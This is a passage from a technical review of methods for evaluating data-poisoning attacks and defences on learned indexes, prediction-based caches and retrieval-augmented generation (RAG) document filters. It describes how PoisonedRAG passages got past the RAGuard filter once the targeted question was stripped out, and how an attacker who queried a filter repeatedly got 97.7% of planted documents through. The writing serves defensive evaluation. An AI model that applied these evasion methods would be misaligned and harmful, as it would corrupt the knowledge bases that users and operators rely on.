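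A test can also be too easy to show whether one decision rule is better than another. Kumar and Sahaym's rule, which sets the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is, changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test conditions. In tests like these, the planted documents are so easy to recognise that the scores cluster at the extremes, and almost any threshold blocks the same documents.

Testers need controls to separate the attacker's skill from the effect of extra data. For an index, they should build one copy with the attacker's keys, one with the same number of random keys, and one with real keys held back from the dataset. Sato and colleagues also tried random keys placed directly beside legitimate ones. Both kinds of random key multiplied the number of segments in the PGM-index by at most 2.42, compared with 120 for the attack, so being close to legitimate keys explains very little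 of the damage.

The control with real keys helps show whether a slowdown comes from the attack or from the index's sensitivity to any change in the distribution of keys. Jue suggests that this sensitivity may explain some of the slowdown that earlier studies attributed to attacks. An operator deciding whether to keep the index needs to measure net harm whatever its cause, but filtering out attackers won't help much if ordinary growth slows the index just as badly.

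Tests of defences need controls as well, because a filter may be detecting a quirk of the test attack. The released code for PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack on document collections, starts every planted passage with the question it targets. Kumar and Sahaym removed only that question. The search system still retrieved 93% of the passages, but a published filter called RAGuard missed 76.3% of them, up from 19.1%.

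Averages can hide local damage. If an attack makes searches for 2% of the keys take ten times as long, and users search for all keys equally often, the average search takes only 18% longer. If those keys receive half of all searches, the average search takes 5.5 times as long. Jue drew test searches uniformly from the original keys, and warns that such overall measures can miss damage confined to one part of the index. Testers should therefore report the worst instances as well as the average, and weight searches by real traffic.

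Repeating a test on the same few instances can make the average look more certain than it is. Kumar and Sahaym ran each test five times with different random seeds, but the filter saw almost the same documents each time. They therefore estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping the five runs for each question together.

Measuring a single resource can be misleading too. For example, you couldn't tell from Jue's search times for ALEX whether poisoning had enlarged the index. When resources have no common unit, the tester should calculate net harm for each one separately. On the Longitudes dataset, the poisoned PGM-index used less than a tenth of the B+-tree's memory but was about 6% slower, so the operator has to decide whether memory or speed matters more.

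Finally, the attacker in the test should know the algorithm's defenses. In their 2025 caching benchmark, Chen and colleagues added random noise to predicted return times and randomly flipped the labels for whether to evict a page. Random errors seldom hit the predictions that matter most. In the two-page cache described earlier, one false prediction about page d caused 999 extra misses. A tester who corrupted one of the 1,002 predictions at random would hit that one about once in a thousand runs, for an average of about one extra miss per run.

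An attacker can learn about a safeguard by using the system. Kumar and Sahaym let an attacker submit up to 500 versions of each document to their filter and see only whether the filter admitted each one. This attacker got 97.7% of the planted documents through. A comparable test for a cache that switches policies when misses accumulate would include an attacker who starts corrupting predictions only after the algorithm has built a large lead over LRU.

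### Failed attacks and upper bounds

One attack's failure doesn't rule out a more damaging attack. The 2020 attack slowed RMI lookups by at most 4%, but poisoning keys designed for the PGM-index later slowed RMIs by up to 33% on real-world data.

An upper bound covers attacks that nobody has tried. A tester can get one by giving the attacker extra powers that make the best attack easy to calculate. Sato and colleagues did this for a straight line fitted to 100 keys, where the attacker wants to make the largest prediction error as big as possible. A real attacker can only insert keys that aren't already in the index. If the attacker could insert the same key repeatedly, the best attack would insert only copies of one legitimate key, and the tester could find it by trying each legitimate key in turn.

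In 8,994 of 9,000 tests, an attack using ordinary, distinct keys did as much harm as this stronger attacker could, so no better attack exists in those cases. Adding the best single key at each step did less harm in 3,105 of the tests, so trying only that method would have underestimated the worst case.

Attacks and upper bounds together narrow the range in which the harm threshold can lie. The threshold is at most m if an attack with a budget of m causes positive average net harm, and above m if an upper bound rules out such harm for every attack with that budget. The bounds described earlier put the PGM-index's threshold for memory use above 10% poison keys on all six real datasets at ε = 128.

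A loose upper bound on damage may be inconclusive. With a robustness of 3, the theorem for the ski-rental rule limits the average damage over the four seasons to 149.5, more than twice the true maximum of 62.5. The tester can find that maximum exactly here, because the forecast can lead to only two purchase days and both are easy to try.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, complain that researchers have no readily available benchmarks for studying attacks and defences across a whole system. Other recent work covers parts of the protocol. The caching benchmark by Chen and colleagues measures the cost of the decisions, but its errors are random. Sato and colleagues compare memory use and time with those of a B+-tree, but they choose keys to increase the number of segments rather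 than to slow searches directly. Kumar and Sahaym convert the filter's decisions into harm per 1,000 queries, but they test each condition on only 40 questions and use the same search model throughout.

For deployed systems, Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting how often a safeguard intervenes or falls back, along with the cost of the task, any violated constraints, and the overhead of prediction and monitoring. An operator who sees only that the safeguard intervened 500 times can't tell whether it prevented harm or caused it. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that incident reviews should determine whether a failure began in the incoming signal, the prediction, the decision or the action.

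### Can system design replace a robust model?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need a model that resists attacks, because changes to the surrounding system can reduce the risk at lower cost. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training a standard one, and the robust model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

They compare the two models with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the fraction of predictions under attack, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes mistakes at its usual rate whether or not it is under attack. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth using only when

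z < pA.

With 95% accuracy and 1% of predictions under attack, the robust model is justified only if it loses at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Training costs make it even harder to justify.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster may have moved the money out of reach. If a mistake under attack costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

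z < cpA / (1 − p + cp).

With c = 100 and the same values of A and p, the robust model would be worth using even if its accuracy fell to about 47%. An operator therefore has to measure how much harm a successful attack causes before using this argument.

Raff and colleagues suggest reducing p without changing the model by restricting who can request predictions, retraining so that attacks go out of date, and adding digital signatures to training records so that later changes are detectable. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which gives an upper bound on p. If an operator checks 300 predictions and finds no attacks, p is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound covers only attacks the checker would recognise and only the period sampled.

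In one case study by Raff and colleagues, fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million. The researchers say that registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been safer, however good the face-recognition model was. In another case, anyone could buy Cylance's antivirus program and study its model, so they consider a more robust model one of the few workable defences. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

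The argument that poisoning is unlikely is weaker for databases. Raff and colleagues put its probability close to zero for an average company, partly on their own judgement. They point out that an attacker who alters stored records would have to get past the signatures on them. But someone who poisons a learned index inserts real keys, and the PACE attack on query planners uses ordinary queries with correct row counts. Signatures on those records would be valid, and restricting access wouldn't stop an employee or customer who is allowed to add data.

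System design also depends on having an affordable fallback. In the electricity-price study, the aluminium plant could respond to a suspected attack by ignoring the forecast and running at a constant rate. Switching would save €96,500 in a month with the stronger attack (ε = 0.5) but cost €305,000 in a month without an attack, so it saves money on average only if more than 76% of the alarms are correct. With the weaker attack (ε = 0.1), switching would cost €288,200 even when the alarm is correct, because the corrupted forecast is still much better than none. A cheaper fallback, such as using yesterday's prices, could change these figures considerably.

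Kumar and Sahaym's measure of harm includes a penalty for each document sent to a human reviewer, as well as for each planted document admitted and each honest one blocked. Without the penalty for review, an operator could eliminate the measured harm by sending every document to a reviewer.

Attackers can also target an expensive fallback. An attacker who triggers a false alarm could make the aluminium plant lose €305,000 in a month, about 18 times the damage from the weaker attack on the forecast. A test of the whole system should therefore include attacks that leave the predictions intact and try only to trigger the fallback.
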